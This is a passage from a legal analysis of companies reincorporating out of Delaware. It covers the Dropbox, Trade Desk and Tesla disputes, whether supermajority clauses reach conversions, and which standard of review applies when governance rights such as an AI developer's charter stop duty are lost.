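A plaintiff therefore cannot rely only on a deal that appears after the boards have approved a move. The plaintiff has to connect the deal to the decision to leave, or to steps the insiders took before the company left. The ruling does not settle whether directors who learn of a disloyal plan between approval and completion must stop and reconsider.

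### The Dropbox suit

A pending case about Dropbox may show how much evidence that connection requires. The D&O Diary suggests the case can be read as an attempt to distinguish the TripAdvisor ruling. Andrew Houston, Dropbox's founder and chief executive, had 77 percent of the votes with a little over a quarter of the shares, because most of his shares carried ten votes each.

The activist investor Half Moon Capital spent 2024 criticizing Dropbox's bet on a new AI product and Houston's control of the company. In October it proposed converting a third of the ten-vote shares into ordinary shares in each of the next three years if the share price stayed below set targets. The main dates below come from Plumbers & Fitters Local 295 Pension Fund's *Verified Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

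| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Half Moon tells Dropbox that it will submit a stockholder proposal |
| September 25, 2024 | Management recommends Nevada to the board |
| October 30, 2024 | Dropbox announces that it will cut about 20 percent of its staff |
| October 31, 2024 | Half Moon submits its proposal on the ten-vote shares |
| December 11, 2024 | Dropbox announces a $2 billion loan and a $1.2 billion share buyback |
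| January 17, 2025 | The board approves the move |
| January 28, 2025 | Houston approves it alone, by written consent |
| February 4, 2025 | The Delaware Supreme Court decides the TripAdvisor appeal |
| February 13, 2025 | The pension fund demands company records |
| February 26, 2025 | The pension fund sues for the records |
| March 5, 2025 | Dropbox becomes a Nevada corporation |

The fund's account of why the insiders acted is only an allegation. The fund filed its first complaint on April 3, 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Dropbox’s Move Prompts Challenge to Delaware Corporate Overhaul* (2025) described it as the first court challenge to that year's changes in Delaware corporate law. The public version of the amended complaint followed on July 6, 2026. The fund's law firm, KTMC, says on its page *Dropbox, Inc* that the defendants moved to dismiss on July 10 and that the parties are still briefing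 the motion. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

#### Why the fund thinks the day was not clear

The fund begins with Dropbox's explanation for the move. National Law Review's *Dropbox Discloses Plan to Move to Nevada* (2025) reported that the company described itself as in a "transformational period" and criticized Delaware's litigation environment. The fund reads this as an admission that the directors wanted protection from lawsuits over the transformation. This argument seems weak, because TripAdvisor's boards also told stockholders that their move would reduce litigation risk, and the court still applied the business judgment rule. The fund points out that TripAdvisor had told its stockholders that the move was not a response to potential claims over past or planned actions. But if that statement made the difference, every company would include it.

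The fund also argues that the move protected the directors from liability for decisions they had already made, such as the staff cuts, the loan and the buyback. This argument fits the cases on past conduct better. But staff cuts and loans are ordinary business decisions that create no liability unless someone breached a duty in making them.

Houston's share sales are a more promising example. The fund alleges that he sold about 2.5 million shares for $69.4 million between September 2024 and January 2025. In most of the preceding months he had sold exactly 82,000 shares. Dropbox then announced weak results on February 20, and its share price fell from $32.67 to $26.73 in two days. In public filings, Houston attributes the sales to a trading plan he adopted in December 2023, which may be a good answer. But if the judge finds it reasonably conceivable that he traded on inside information, the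 fund will have a specific claim of disloyalty that predates the move, against the person who approved the move on his own.

The fund's evidence of threatened litigation is weaker. Half Moon wanted to change the charter, but the fund does not allege that Half Moon threatened to sue. The fund demanded records after the board and Houston had approved the move, though three weeks before it took effect. That demand could count only if the day must be clear when the move takes effect, rather than when it is approved. Even then, *Orloff* and *Sutherland* suggest that a suit for records is not enough unless the move would impair a claim.

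Finally, the fund alleges that Houston may be preparing to take Dropbox private. The buybacks reduce the number of shares held by others, and the board exempted him from Nevada's restrictions on mergers with large stockholders. The exemption benefits only him, so it looks like the kind of concrete step that footnote 249 describes. But the board's resolution also stated that the restrictions would not have applied to him anyway, and the fund identifies no offer, price or negotiation.

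On these allegations, the share sales look like the fund's strongest ground for entire fairness review. The defendants can reply that Delaware law still governs anything Houston did before March 2025, so the move took little away from stockholders. The fund answers that stockholders lost the means to pursue claims against him, because Nevada gives them almost no access to records and the move ended their Delaware claims on the company's behalf. It also argues for enhanced scrutiny, denies that the approvals meet Delaware's statutory safe harbor, and asks the court to undo the move.

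#### Getting the evidence in time

A plaintiff who suspects that a reincorporation was not made on a clear day may have little time to investigate. Dropbox disclosed its move on January 31, 2025 and completed it 33 days later. The fund alleges that management had originally planned a stockholder meeting with a full proxy statement, and that the switch to written consent was partly meant to prevent anyone from blocking the move in court. The fund sued for records before the move took effect to preserve its rights under Delaware law, and received board minutes on March 27.

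In June 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the advertising company The Trade Desk did not have to hand over directors' emails about its move to Nevada, according to Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight*. The clear-day test depends heavily on what directors knew and intended, but plaintiffs may have to prove this using only formal minutes, which boards often prepare with lawyers' help. A private AI developer would be even harder to investigate, because it makes few public filings and its founder might also be able to approve a move by written consent.

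### Four hypothetical moves

A hypothetical AI developer has a controlling founder and a stop duty in its Delaware charter. It converts into a Nevada corporation whose charter omits the duty. The four versions of this case below are ordered from the clearest day to the least clear. They cover only the benefit of protection from lawsuits, because losing the duty raises a separate question about the standard of review.

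1. The developer's models are years away from meeting the stop condition. Nobody has complained about the directors, and the founder has no deal in mind. This is a clear day, and the business judgment rule applies to the added protection from lawsuits.

2. The developer expects its next training run to meet the stop condition within two months. Nobody has threatened to sue, and the founder will not be on the other side of any contract. The day is probably still clear. A plaintiff could point out that the justices were discussing "unspecified corporate actions", whereas this training run is specific and imminent. But the run may breach no duty once the new charter is in force, and the plaintiff would still need to identify a benefit that the other stockholders do not share.

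3. The founder also owns a data-center business. Before the move, his lawyers draft a contract for the developer to rent computing power from it at well above the market price, and the developer signs after the move. Footnote 249 fits these facts closely. A court could apply a stricter standard to the conversion, and Delaware law could still govern the founder's preparations.

4. The directors have already let a training run continue past the stop condition, knowing that the charter forbade it. A stockholder accuses them in writing and demands records. They respond with a merger into a Nevada company, which their lawyers say will end the stockholder's right to sue on the developer's behalf. This day is not clear. The directors know of a viable claim, Delaware's exculpation clause would not cover a knowing violation, and the merger would remove the person trying to enforce it, so *Riverstone*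 and *Harris* point to entire fairness.

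## Whether a charter's supermajority clause applies to a conversion

A company can leave Delaware only if enough stockholders vote for the move. How many votes it needs is a question of legal authority, the first of Delaware's two tests. Section 266 requires only a majority, but some charters require two-thirds to change their most important provisions. A conversion replaces the whole charter, so a stockholder of The Trade Desk and a stockholder of Tesla each argued, unsuccessfully, that the two-thirds requirement should apply.

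### The Trade Desk vote

Jeff Green, The Trade Desk's co-founder and chief executive, controlled the company with 49 percent of the votes. Article X of its charter required holders of 66⅔ percent of the voting power to approve any decision "to amend or repeal" Articles VI to X, or to adopt a provision inconsistent with them, according to Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules No Supermajority for Nevada Reincorporation* (2024). The board approved converting the company to a Nevada corporation on September 20, 2024, called a stockholder meeting for November 14, and told stockholders that a majority vote would be enough.

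Stephen Gunderson, a Trade Desk stockholder, sued to stop the vote on the company's conversion to a Nevada corporation. According to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2025), the defendants eventually conceded that the Nevada charter would differ from provisions that Article X protected, leaving only a question of law. Vice Chancellor Paul Fioravanti of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the company eight days before the meeting, in *Gunderson v. Trade Desk, Inc.* (2024).

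The ruling made a large difference to the outside stockholders, who held the other 51 percent of the votes. Green needed just over 1 more percentage point for a majority, or about 2 percent of the outside votes. He would have needed 17⅔ more points to reach 66⅔ percent, or about 35 percent of the outside votes. Outside support for either TripAdvisor conversion was at most 30.4 percent, which would have given Green a majority but not two-thirds.

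A two-thirds requirement protects outside stockholders only if the founder holds less than two-thirds of the votes. Andrew Houston held 77 percent of the votes at Dropbox, so he could have met either a simple majority or a two-thirds requirement alone.

### Independent legal significance

Fioravanti based his decision on the doctrine of independent legal significance. Delaware's corporation statute often provides several ways to reach the same result, each with its own conditions. Under the doctrine, a company that meets the conditions of the section it uses does not have to meet those of another. Delaware judges have applied the doctrine for about 90 years. Fioravanti called it "a bedrock of Delaware corporate law", according to *Supermajority Requirement Inapplicable in the Context of a Reincorporation to Nevada*, by the Fried Frank lawyers Weinstein, Richter and Epstein.

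Section 242 of the statute governs charter amendments and requires a majority vote unless the charter sets a higher one. The Trade Desk was using section 266, so Gunderson could win only if Article X reached beyond amendments under section 242. Fioravanti gave several reasons why it did not:

- The wording of Article X closely resembles that of section 242. The corporation statute is by law part of every Delaware charter, so he read the two together.
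- Other clauses in the charter mentioned mergers and consolidations by name. The drafters therefore knew how to cover a particular kind of transaction when they wanted to.
- The Nevada charter would not amend the Delaware one. The statute's definition of a "certificate of incorporation" includes several kinds of document that companies file with the Secretary of State, but not the documents for a conversion. He therefore treated the Nevada charter as a separate document and not as a new version of the old one.
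- Delaware courts enforce a supermajority requirement only if it is "clear and unambiguous", a phrase that the blog Delaware Litigation quotes from the opinion.

The third reason is less complete than the others because it explains only why the new charter does not amend the old one. Article X also covered repeal, and a company can repeal a document without replacing it. Fioravanti had to rely on the link with section 242 and on earlier merger cases to address repeal.

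### What Warner and Avatex taught drafters

Those cases mostly concerned preferred stock, which carries special rights such as priority for dividends. Charters often give preferred stockholders a separate vote on changes that would harm them, and companies have tried to avoid that vote by making the change through a merger.

In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), the Court of Chancery allowed a merger to proceed without a separate vote of the preferred stockholders, even though it could have harmed them in a way that would have required their vote if done by charter amendment. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that preferred stockholders were entitled to vote on a merger because their charter, unlike the one in *Warner*, gave them a vote on any amendment or repeal "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

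The justices in *Avatex* also gave instructions for future drafting, which the law firm Troutman quotes in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Proposed Conversion Did Not Trigger a Blocking Right* (2025). Preferred stockholders get no separate vote on a merger if the clause mentions only amendment, alteration or repeal, but if the drafter adds the phrase about mergers, they get a vote on any merger that has one of those effects.

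Gunderson argued that this rule applied only to preferred stock. Fioravanti disagreed, because supermajority requirements must be as clear as preferred stock rights and at least one earlier decision had applied the rule to common stock. He then extended the rule from mergers to conversions. Article X of the charter mentioned neither mergers nor conversions, so a majority vote was enough.

### The argument that a conversion repeals the charter

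Gunderson asked the court to look at the substance of the transaction. Most people would say a company that replaces its entire charter has repealed it. Under the court's reading, The Trade Desk needed two-thirds of the votes to change one protected article, but only a majority to discard all of them. That result is hard to reconcile with the apparent purpose of Article X, which was to stop a large stockholder from changing the charter's main terms with little support from other stockholders.

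Fioravanti replied that formality has practical value, because companies and investors need to know in advance which vote a transaction requires. He also thought lawyers had ample notice, since Delaware courts had told them for decades what to write if they wanted a supermajority clause to cover more than direct amendments. When lawyers leave those words out, he said, a court will infer that they meant to.

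One answer is that the notice concerned mergers. Conversions required a unanimous vote until August 2022, so a lawyer drafting a charter before then had no reason to add a two-thirds requirement for them. The Trade Desk went public in 2016, and if Article X dates from around that time, its omission of conversions is weak evidence of what anyone intended.

But that does not explain why Article X did not mention mergers. A majority could already move a company out of Delaware through a merger, so a drafter who wanted to prevent that had a reason to use the *Avatex* phrase. The gap in Article X existed before the 2022 amendments, which made it easier to exploit.

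The argument from notice is also weaker for investors than for lawyers, because investors in a public company do not write its charter and few will know a 1998 case about preferred stock. Courts sometimes help people in that position by interpreting an ambiguous document against the party that wrote it. Fioravanti refused to do so because he did not think Article X was ambiguous.

Fioravanti probably had little choice but to hold that the clause did not apply. If replacing a charter through a conversion counts as repealing it, so should replacing one through a merger, and then the extra words in *Avatex* would have been unnecessary. The Delaware Supreme Court decided *Avatex*, and a trial judge cannot overrule it. Fioravanti could still consider later whether the conversion was unfair, because independent legal significance does not protect a transaction from the second, equitable test.

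### Tesla's move to Texas

The same question decided whether Tesla's move to Texas was valid. On June 13, 2024, holders of 63 percent of the outstanding shares voted for the move, more than a majority but less than two-thirds, according to *Donald Ball v. Tesla, Inc., et al.* (Chancellor McCormick, 2025).

A week before the vote, stockholder Donald Ball sued over Article IX of Tesla's charter, which required 66⅔ percent of the voting power to "amend, alter or repeal" certain articles. Ball (2024), in *Verified Stockholder Class Action Complaint*, called the conversion a "wholesale repeal" of the charter. He pointed out that Tesla had told stockholders the existing charter would no longer be in effect afterward.

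Ball also had a narrower argument based on differences between the two charters. The Texas charter would let stockholders act by unanimous written consent and would let holders of half the shares call a special meeting, neither of which the Delaware charter allowed. These changes gave stockholders slightly more power, but Article IX did not distinguish between changes that helped them and those that hurt them.

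Tesla's clause was broader than The Trade Desk's in some respects. It applied "notwithstanding any other provision" of the charter and in addition to any vote required by law. It also covered new provisions that conflicted with the "purpose and intent" of the protected articles. Those phrases may not have helped Ball, because the clause applied only if Tesla amended or repealed the charter or adopted something as part of it.

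While the case was pending, Fioravanti decided *Gunderson*. Both sides agreed that Tesla would win if the court followed his reasoning. McCormick adopted that reasoning in a three-page letter on March 3, 2025, without discussing the differences between the two clauses. A stockholder with a clause like Tesla's could still rely on those differences, but would have to overcome two decisions.

Both judges entered their rulings as partial final judgments, which allowed an immediate appeal. The Trade Desk completed its move, as the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) noted in a separate case. The Delaware Supreme Court had not ruled on the question by early December 2026, so the rule for conversions comes from two trial-court decisions, although *Avatex* supports the reasoning behind it.

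### Wording that covers a conversion

Delaware's statute allows a charter to require a higher vote for any corporate action, so a company can entrench a provision against conversion if the charter's wording covers conversions. The table shows how a court would probably apply four versions of a clause that requires a two-thirds vote to remove a protected article.

| Wording | Direct amendment | Merger that removes the article | Conversion that removes the article |
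|---|---|---|---|
| "amend or repeal" | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| "amend or repeal, by amendment or otherwise" | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| "amend or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| "amend or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise" | Covered | Covered | Covered |

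The words "or otherwise" alone are unlikely to make a supermajority clause apply to a conversion. In a footnote that Delaware Litigation quotes, Fioravanti explained that a consent right over mergers "must refer specifically to a merger." A clause that names no transaction would have the same problem with conversions, even though "otherwise" could cover one in ordinary English.

The full *Avatex* phrase is more likely to cover a conversion. A conversion has much in common with a merger or consolidation, so a judge could easily conclude that "otherwise" includes it. Section 266(k) of the statute, which Ball cited, also supports that reading, because it applies a charter's restrictions on mergers to conversions unless the charter provides otherwise. The section did not help Ball because Article IX did not mention mergers and so, under *Avatex*, did not restrict them.

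Relying on the *Avatex* phrase still carries some risk. Stark (2024), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects the Application of a Supermajority Stockholder Charter Vote*, reads *Gunderson* as requiring a specific reference to conversions. That reading may be broader than Fioravanti had to decide, since Article X lacked the whole phrase. But Fioravanti also insisted that a supermajority clause leave "no doubt" about what stockholders intended, and whether section 266(k) applies may depend on a clause's date. Adding the word "conversion", as Weinstein and colleagues recommend, removes most of the risk without any drawback.

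A more careful clause would cover the transaction itself as well as its effect on the charter. For example:

> Without the approval of holders of at least two-thirds of the voting power of all outstanding shares, the corporation may not:
>
> (a) amend, alter or repeal this Article, or adopt any provision inconsistent with it, whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, transfer, domestication, continuance or otherwise; or
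>
> (b) complete any such transaction unless this Article, including its voting requirement, will appear in substantially the same form in the governing document of the resulting entity and of any entity whose shares the stockholders receive.

Paragraph (a) follows the cases. Paragraph (b) restricts the conversion directly because of Fioravanti's point that a new state's charter does not amend the old one. The company therefore could not avoid the vote by arguing that it had amended nothing. The words "transfer", "domestication" and "continuance" are there to cover moves to another country.

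The last few words of paragraph (b) address a different way around the clause. A company can merge with a subsidiary of a new Nevada parent and survive with its Delaware charter intact, while its stockholders receive shares in the parent. The parent would then hold all the votes in the Delaware company and could delete the protected article at any time. A clause that depended only on the resulting company's charter would not cover this merger.

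Whether a supermajority clause applies to a move depends more on the move's legal form than on what the company calls it. Elevai Labs told investors that its stockholders had approved a "re-domestication" to Nevada, but Cal Corporate Law's *Another Delaware Corporation Announces Stockholder Approval Of Nevada Reincorporation* points out that the company was merging into a Nevada subsidiary. A clause that named only conversions and domestications would not clearly have covered that merger.

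The protected provision, whether a voting right or a stop duty, should also be written out in the charter. According to Richards, Layton & Finger, the Court of Chancery held in *Seavitt v. N-Able* (2024) that a charter cannot adopt the substantive governance terms of an outside contract just by referring to them. A charter that only refers to a separate safety agreement might therefore not entrench that agreement's terms.

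Stockholders need to secure this wording before a founder wants to reincorporate the company elsewhere. To add it to an existing charter, the board must propose it and normally a majority of the outstanding votes must approve it. If a founder with 49 percent of the votes opposed the change, more than 98 percent of the other votes would have to be cast in favor.

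## Which standard governs the loss of governance rights

If a supermajority clause does not cover conversions, an ordinary majority can lawfully remove it by moving the company to another state. Stockholders who object must then rely on Delaware's second test, under which a court decides whether the insiders fulfilled their duties.

The TripAdvisor ruling does not settle which standard of review applies to the loss of governance rights, because the court based it on the uncertain value of future lawsuits. A governance right, such as a veto, a separate class vote or a two-thirds voting requirement, ends on the day the conversion takes effect.

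The TripAdvisor, Trade Desk and Tesla decisions all leave open which standard governs the loss of governance rights. Vice Chancellor Laster assumed that a transaction cutting back those rights would trigger entire fairness, but the TripAdvisor plaintiffs complained about litigation rights. The Delaware Supreme Court summarized his assumption without endorsing or rejecting it. In the Trade Desk case, Stephen Gunderson also argued that the conversion was unfair, and Vice Chancellor Fioravanti left that argument for a later stage, according to Weinstein and colleagues. A judge would therefore have to reason mostly from cases about companies that changed their voting rules without leaving Delaware, and those cases support three different answers.

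### Business judgment: every stockholder loses the same right

The argument for the business judgment rule has three premises:

1. The new charter takes the same right away from every share.
2. A controller who ends up stronger as a result has not received a non-ratable benefit.
3. Independent directors recommended the change, and stockholders approved it by the vote that the statute requires.

The main authority is a case about Cincinnati Milacron, a machine tool maker. In 1986 the company gave every existing common share ten votes. A share dropped to one vote when its owner sold it, and regained the other nine once the buyer had held it for three years. The founding Geier family and the company's employee benefit plans together had more than half the votes. The new voting rules tended to strengthen their control and let them sell some shares without losing it.

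Chief Justice Veasey upheld the plan in *Williams v. Geier* (1996), writing for a 3–2 majority. The plan's terms were the same for all stockholders, and seven of the ten directors were independent. The plaintiff had no evidence that the family dominated the board or that the directors were trying to keep their jobs.

The stockholder vote was just as important to the decision. More than 72 percent of the common shares voted for the plan, but if the family group cast all its votes in favor, only about 48 percent of the other shares supported it. Veasey considered that irrelevant because Delaware's statute does not require approval by a majority of the minority. He also wrote that controlling stockholders may vote in their own economic interest, as long as they do not breach their duties to the other stockholders.

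The two dissenters would have required full judicial scrutiny. The company had told stockholders that approval was "virtually assured", and the people who assured it were the ones who stood to gain. The company had also warned that stockholders who voted for the plan might later lack the votes to repeal it.

#### How far *Williams* reaches

*Williams* is still good law, but it fits a conversion that removes an entrenched right less well than it first appears to.

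Under Milacron's plan, any investor could get ten votes per share by keeping the shares for three years, and the trial judge relied on this in finding the plan reasonable. But stockholders cannot earn back a veto that the new charter omits. Some governance rights, such as a class vote or a named investor's right to consent, also belong to only some stockholders, so the first premise fails for those rights.

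Milacron needed only a majority to amend its charter, and it got one. When a company converts to avoid a two-thirds clause, it relies on a majority vote that the clause was meant to make insufficient. That vote may be legally valid, but it is weak evidence that stockholders as a group agreed to give up the protection.

The procedural stage also matters. *Williams* ended on summary judgment, nearly ten years after the plaintiff sued, when the parties had almost finished gathering evidence. Veasey emphasized that the plaintiff had had ample opportunity to find proof of wrongdoing. A stockholder who challenges a conversion will usually face a motion to dismiss long before the parties have gathered that much evidence.

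The Delaware Supreme Court has since explained *Williams* fairly narrowly. In its 2024 *Match Group* decision, it said that entire fairness had not applied in *Williams* because the controlling stockholders "received the same benefit as other stockholders." On that reading, defendants need the benefit to be the same in substance, and a new charter that merely uses the same words for every share would not be enough.

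### Entire fairness: the controller gains power at once

A plaintiff who wants entire fairness would argue as follows:

1. Control of a company is valuable, and a right that limits the controller makes it less valuable.
2. When that right disappears, the controller gains power that the other stockholders lose.
3. The controller has the added power as soon as the conversion takes effect, so the benefit does not depend on a later lawsuit.

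The best support comes from a dispute over NRG Yield, a company that owned power plants and other energy assets. Its parent, NRG Energy, had about 65 percent of the votes when Yield went public in 2013. Yield kept issuing shares to pay for new assets, which reduced NRG Energy's share of the votes to about 55 percent by the fall of 2014. A financial adviser warned that its share could fall below 50.1 percent as early as 2015.

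NRG proposed a new kind of share with a hundredth of a vote. All stockholders would receive these shares in the same proportion, one for each share they already held. But Yield could then buy assets with the new shares, and it would have to issue 100 of them to dilute NRG's votes as much as one ordinary share would.

In *IRA Trust FBO Bobbie Ahmed v. Crane* (2017), Chancellor Bouchard held that the reclassification of NRG Yield's stock was presumptively subject to entire fairness because it gave NRG, the controlling stockholder, a benefit that the other stockholders did not receive. NRG could keep control while Yield continued to grow by issuing shares. He dismissed the suit only because NRG had agreed from the start to seek approval from both an independent committee and the outside stockholders.

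The defendants had relied on *Sinclair Oil v. Levien*, a 1971 case in which a parent owned 97 percent of a subsidiary and had it pay large dividends. Every stockholder received the same amount per share, so the Delaware Supreme Court did not apply the strict test. Bouchard thought the comparison failed because a dollar is worth the same to everyone who receives it, while a device for preserving control is useful only to the controller. (The remark about dollars is a fair way to put his distinction, though he expressed it as a question of what the parent received "to the exclusion of" the minority.)

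NRG also argued that no investor could reasonably have expected control to pass to the public, because its prospectus had announced its intention to keep control. Bouchard replied that NRG had nevertheless been about to lose control. The same argument could arise in conversions, because founders often disclose when a company goes public that they intend to stay in charge. Such a general warning would probably not prevent strict review of a later step that removes a limit on their power.

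#### Whether the gain is still too speculative

Defendants would use the TripAdvisor ruling to attack the third premise. A veto ends when the conversion takes effect, but the controller benefits only if he later wants something the veto would have blocked. If no vote on such a matter is expected, the gain may look as "hypothetical and contingent" as protection from lawsuits that nobody has brought.

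This is a serious objection, because showing that stockholders have certainly lost something does not show that the controller has gained something material. The best reply is that control has a recognized value even when nobody plans to abuse it. Bouchard noted that a controller can decide who sits on the board, direct the business and seek a higher price for its shares. He did not require the plaintiff to identify a particular decision NRG would make with its majority.

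However, NRG faced an imminent loss of control and said in its own proposal that the new shares would prevent it. A founder whose control is secure gains less from removing a veto that nobody was likely to use. A plaintiff will therefore have a much better case with evidence that the right was about to matter, such as board papers about a proposal that the minority would have blocked.

#### Whether *Crane* can be reconciled with *Williams*

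As a trial-court decision, *Crane* cannot overrule *Williams*, but Bouchard distinguished *Williams* on two grounds. First, NRG's control over Yield's board was obvious, whereas the plaintiff in *Williams* had not shown that the family controlled Milacron's board. Second, the parties in *Crane* had not yet gathered evidence about why the directors acted. He cited a 2013 hearing on Google's plan to issue nonvoting shares, where Chancellor Strine said that if *Williams* applied, much of the trial would be about whether the directors were independent and well motivated.

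Both cases can therefore apply to the same conversion at different stages. A stockholder could defeat a motion to dismiss under *Crane* and still lose under *Williams* after discovery if the evidence shows that an independent board had good reasons to drop the right.

Defendants might also argue that a conversion is not a deal with the controller, but this argument seems weak. It would rely on the Match decision, which described entire fairness as the standard for "transactions between a controlled corporation and a controlling stockholder" in which the controller receives a non-ratable benefit. In the TripAdvisor appeal, however, the Delaware Supreme Court repeated that entire fairness can also apply when the controller is on only one side of a transaction but gets a unique benefit. The court then decided the case by asking whether Maffei had received such a benefit, and did not treat the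 form of the transaction as an obstacle.

Entire fairness is much harder to argue for if the company has no controller, because the plaintiff would have to show that the directors themselves received a material benefit. The plaintiff could do so if the lost right threatened the directors' seats, but most governance rights do not.

### Enhanced scrutiny: the move is a defense against stockholders

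Enhanced scrutiny could fill that gap, because it does not require a non-ratable benefit. The most relevant cases behind the standard are *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985) and *Blasius Industries v. Atlas* (1988). In *Unocal*, the Delaware Supreme Court required directors who adopt a takeover defense to show that they faced a threat and responded reasonably. In *Blasius*, a large stockholder asked the others to expand Atlas's board from seven directors to fifteen, which would have let them elect a new majority. The board quickly added two directors of its own choosing. The Court of Chancery held that directors who act mainly to obstruct a vote of this kind need a "compelling justification".

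The Delaware Supreme Court combined these tests in *Coster v. UIP Companies* (2023). Two stockholders each owned half of UIP, a real-estate business, and could not agree on who should be on the board. One of them, Marion Coster, asked a court to appoint a custodian. The board responded by selling new shares to a longtime employee, which cut Coster's stake to a third and ended the deadlock.

Under *Coster*, directors who interfere with an election, or with voting rights in a contest for control, must have faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and acted for a proper, unselfish reason. Their response must also have been reasonable, without coercing stockholders or making it impossible for them to prevail. UIP's board met this standard because the courts accepted that a custodian could have destroyed the business and that the employee had long expected to receive shares.

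This test could suit a conversion well. Suppose an investor is about to use a consent right to block a plan the directors favor, and the board moves the company to Nevada under a charter that omits the right. The directors would have to explain what threat the investor posed to the company, beyond blocking their plan, and why the company needed to remove the right permanently.

#### The obstacle of stockholder approval

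*Williams* is again the main obstacle to applying *Unocal* or *Blasius*. Veasey held that neither applied because Milacron's stockholders had approved the plan, so the board had not acted unilaterally. Section 266 requires a stockholder vote, so defendants can make the same argument about every conversion. *Coster* does not remove this problem, because UIP's directors issued the new shares without stockholder approval.

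A plaintiff could answer that stockholders must have a real opportunity to vote. Veasey accepted that *Blasius* is appropriate when directors mainly want to impede stockholders' voting and do not give them a "full and fair opportunity to vote." Every Milacron stockholder could vote at a meeting, but when a founder approves a conversion alone by written consent, the other stockholders have no opportunity to vote.

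This distinction is reasonable but may not be enough. Veasey relied on *Stroud v. Grace* (1992), in which the court treated the approval of a set of amendments as effective even though four directors controlled most of the 78 percent of shares that supported it. If a controller's votes count at a meeting whose result is certain, defendants will argue that it should not matter whether the company held one.

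Coercion is a stronger ground when the facts support it. In *Lacos Land v. Arden Group* (1986), a dominant stockholder threatened to oppose transactions that would benefit the company unless the other stockholders approved a plan to increase his voting power. The Court of Chancery blocked the plan because the threat gave stockholders a reason to vote for it that was unrelated to its merits. A founder would create the same problem by threatening to block the company's next fundraising unless it moved to Nevada, but not by accurately telling stockholders that he has enough votes to approve the move.

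#### The defensive-measure claim against Dropbox

The suit over Dropbox's move to Nevada may test these limits. In a separate count, the Plumbers & Fitters Local 295 Pension Fund alleges that the reincorporation was a defensive measure. It argues that the directors must justify the move under enhanced scrutiny because the activist investor Half Moon threatened the board's AI strategy and Andrew Houston's control, and the move protected both from challenge.

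The part about control has a practical weakness. Even if the company had stayed in the state, Houston could have voted down Half Moon's proposal to phase out the ten-vote shares, and the board could have refused to put forward the charter amendment. Since Half Moon could not have won the vote, it is hard to say that the move interfered with it.

The part about policy is more plausible, since directors can feel threatened by a critic who lacks the votes to remove them. But *Unocal* applies to unilateral board action, and Dropbox will presumably argue that Houston's consent counts as stockholder approval. The fund's reply may depend on whether the judge thinks Houston's consent alone deserves the weight that Veasey gave to the stockholder vote at Milacron's meeting.

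A ruling for the fund on this count would affect other companies. In March 2023, TripAdvisor's managers told their board that a move to Nevada might deter hostile takeover attempts. The plaintiffs in *Palkon v. Maffei* did not ask for enhanced scrutiny, so the justices did not have to decide whether such a remark makes a reincorporation defensive.

### When a state regulator stepped in

Regulators, as well as judges, have reviewed the loss of governance rights. In the 1950s, California's Commissioner of Corporations, John Sobieski, directly considered whether it was fair for Western Air Lines to end cumulative voting, and he tried to prevent the change.

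Under ordinary voting, a majority can fill every seat on the board. Cumulative voting gives each share as many votes as there are seats and lets its owner put them all on one candidate, so a large enough minority can elect a director. Western began as a California company and reincorporated in Delaware in 1928. Its Delaware charter kept cumulative voting, which Delaware law permitted but did not require.

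Stockholders kept cumulative voting for 28 years after the move. In April 1956 a group of minority stockholders used it to elect two of Western's 13 directors. The board then enlarged itself to 15 seats and proposed to abolish cumulative voting. That October, stockholders cast 442,780 votes for the proposal and 199,810 against, out of 743,963 shares. The opponents had enough shares to elect four of the 15 directors under cumulative voting, but could not be sure of electing any under ordinary voting.

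California required a permit to sell securities in the state, and its statute defined a sale to include a change in the rights of existing shares. Sobieski refused the permit. He found that management was determined to keep control and would not tolerate interference from minority directors. He also found that the change would be "unfair, unjust and inequitable" to the many stockholders who lived in California, who together held more than 30 percent of the shares. He thought the "fiction of Delaware residence" should give way to the company's actual connections with California.

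Western argued that its voting rules were an internal affair, and a trial court agreed. In 1961 a California appeals court reversed that decision in *Western Air Lines, Inc. v. Sobieski*. It held that Sobieski had authority to act because the statute plainly covered a change in stockholders' rights, even if the company completed the change by filing a document in Delaware.

The victory did not quickly restore the minority's votes. The same dispute was still in court seven years later, in *Western Air Lines, Inc. v. Schutzbank* (Roth, 1968). Roth's companion opinion records that Western held its elections from 1958 to 1961 by ordinary voting while the first appeal was pending.

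Sobieski was applying a securities statute, so his findings are not authority on directors' duties to stockholders under Delaware law. They are still a useful contrast with *Williams*. Both companies changed a voting rule on formally equal terms and won majority approval. Sobieski gave weight to the purpose of the change and to the people who would lose by it, much as the *Williams* dissenters later wanted to.

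The history also points to a way around strict review. A company can keep a governance right in its new charter and delete it years later under the new state's law. Stockholders would have lost nothing specific on the day of the conversion, and a Delaware judge would probably regard the later deletion as speculative.

### How the answers apply to three rights

Which of the three standards is likely to apply depends largely on who held the lost right and who gains from its removal. The examples below assume that the company did not obtain the independent approvals that can restore judicial deference.

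#### A minority's board seat

Suppose a charter lets the preferred stockholders elect one of seven directors. A founder with 55 percent of the ordinary votes elects the other six. The company converts, and under its new charter the founder can elect all seven.

Entire fairness is the best-supported standard here, and its support is fairly firm. One group loses a right that the others never had, and the founder fills the empty seat. The plan in *Williams* survived because it treated stockholders equally, which this change does not. The change also transfers power more directly than the one in *Crane*, where the minority kept all its existing votes.

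The founder's best defense is that the seat is immaterial, because one director out of seven cannot win a vote. But that director takes part in the board's discussions, sees its papers and does not depend on the founder for reelection. Removing the only such director is likely to matter to a founder who expects disagreement. It may not matter if the preferred stockholders have left the seat vacant for years.

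The answer is less certain if the minority wins its seat through cumulative voting, as Western's did, because every share then has the same right and loses it. A judge who followed *Williams* closely could apply the business judgment rule, while one who followed *Crane* would ask who benefits in practice. *Crane* seems the better guide when a controller dominates the board, because cumulative voting has little use except to stockholders whom the majority would otherwise outvote.

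If the company has no controller, enhanced scrutiny is the natural alternative. The argument for applying it would be strongest if the directors timed the conversion to take effect just before an election that the minority expected to influence. The plaintiff would still have to overcome the stockholder vote.

#### A 75 percent amendment threshold

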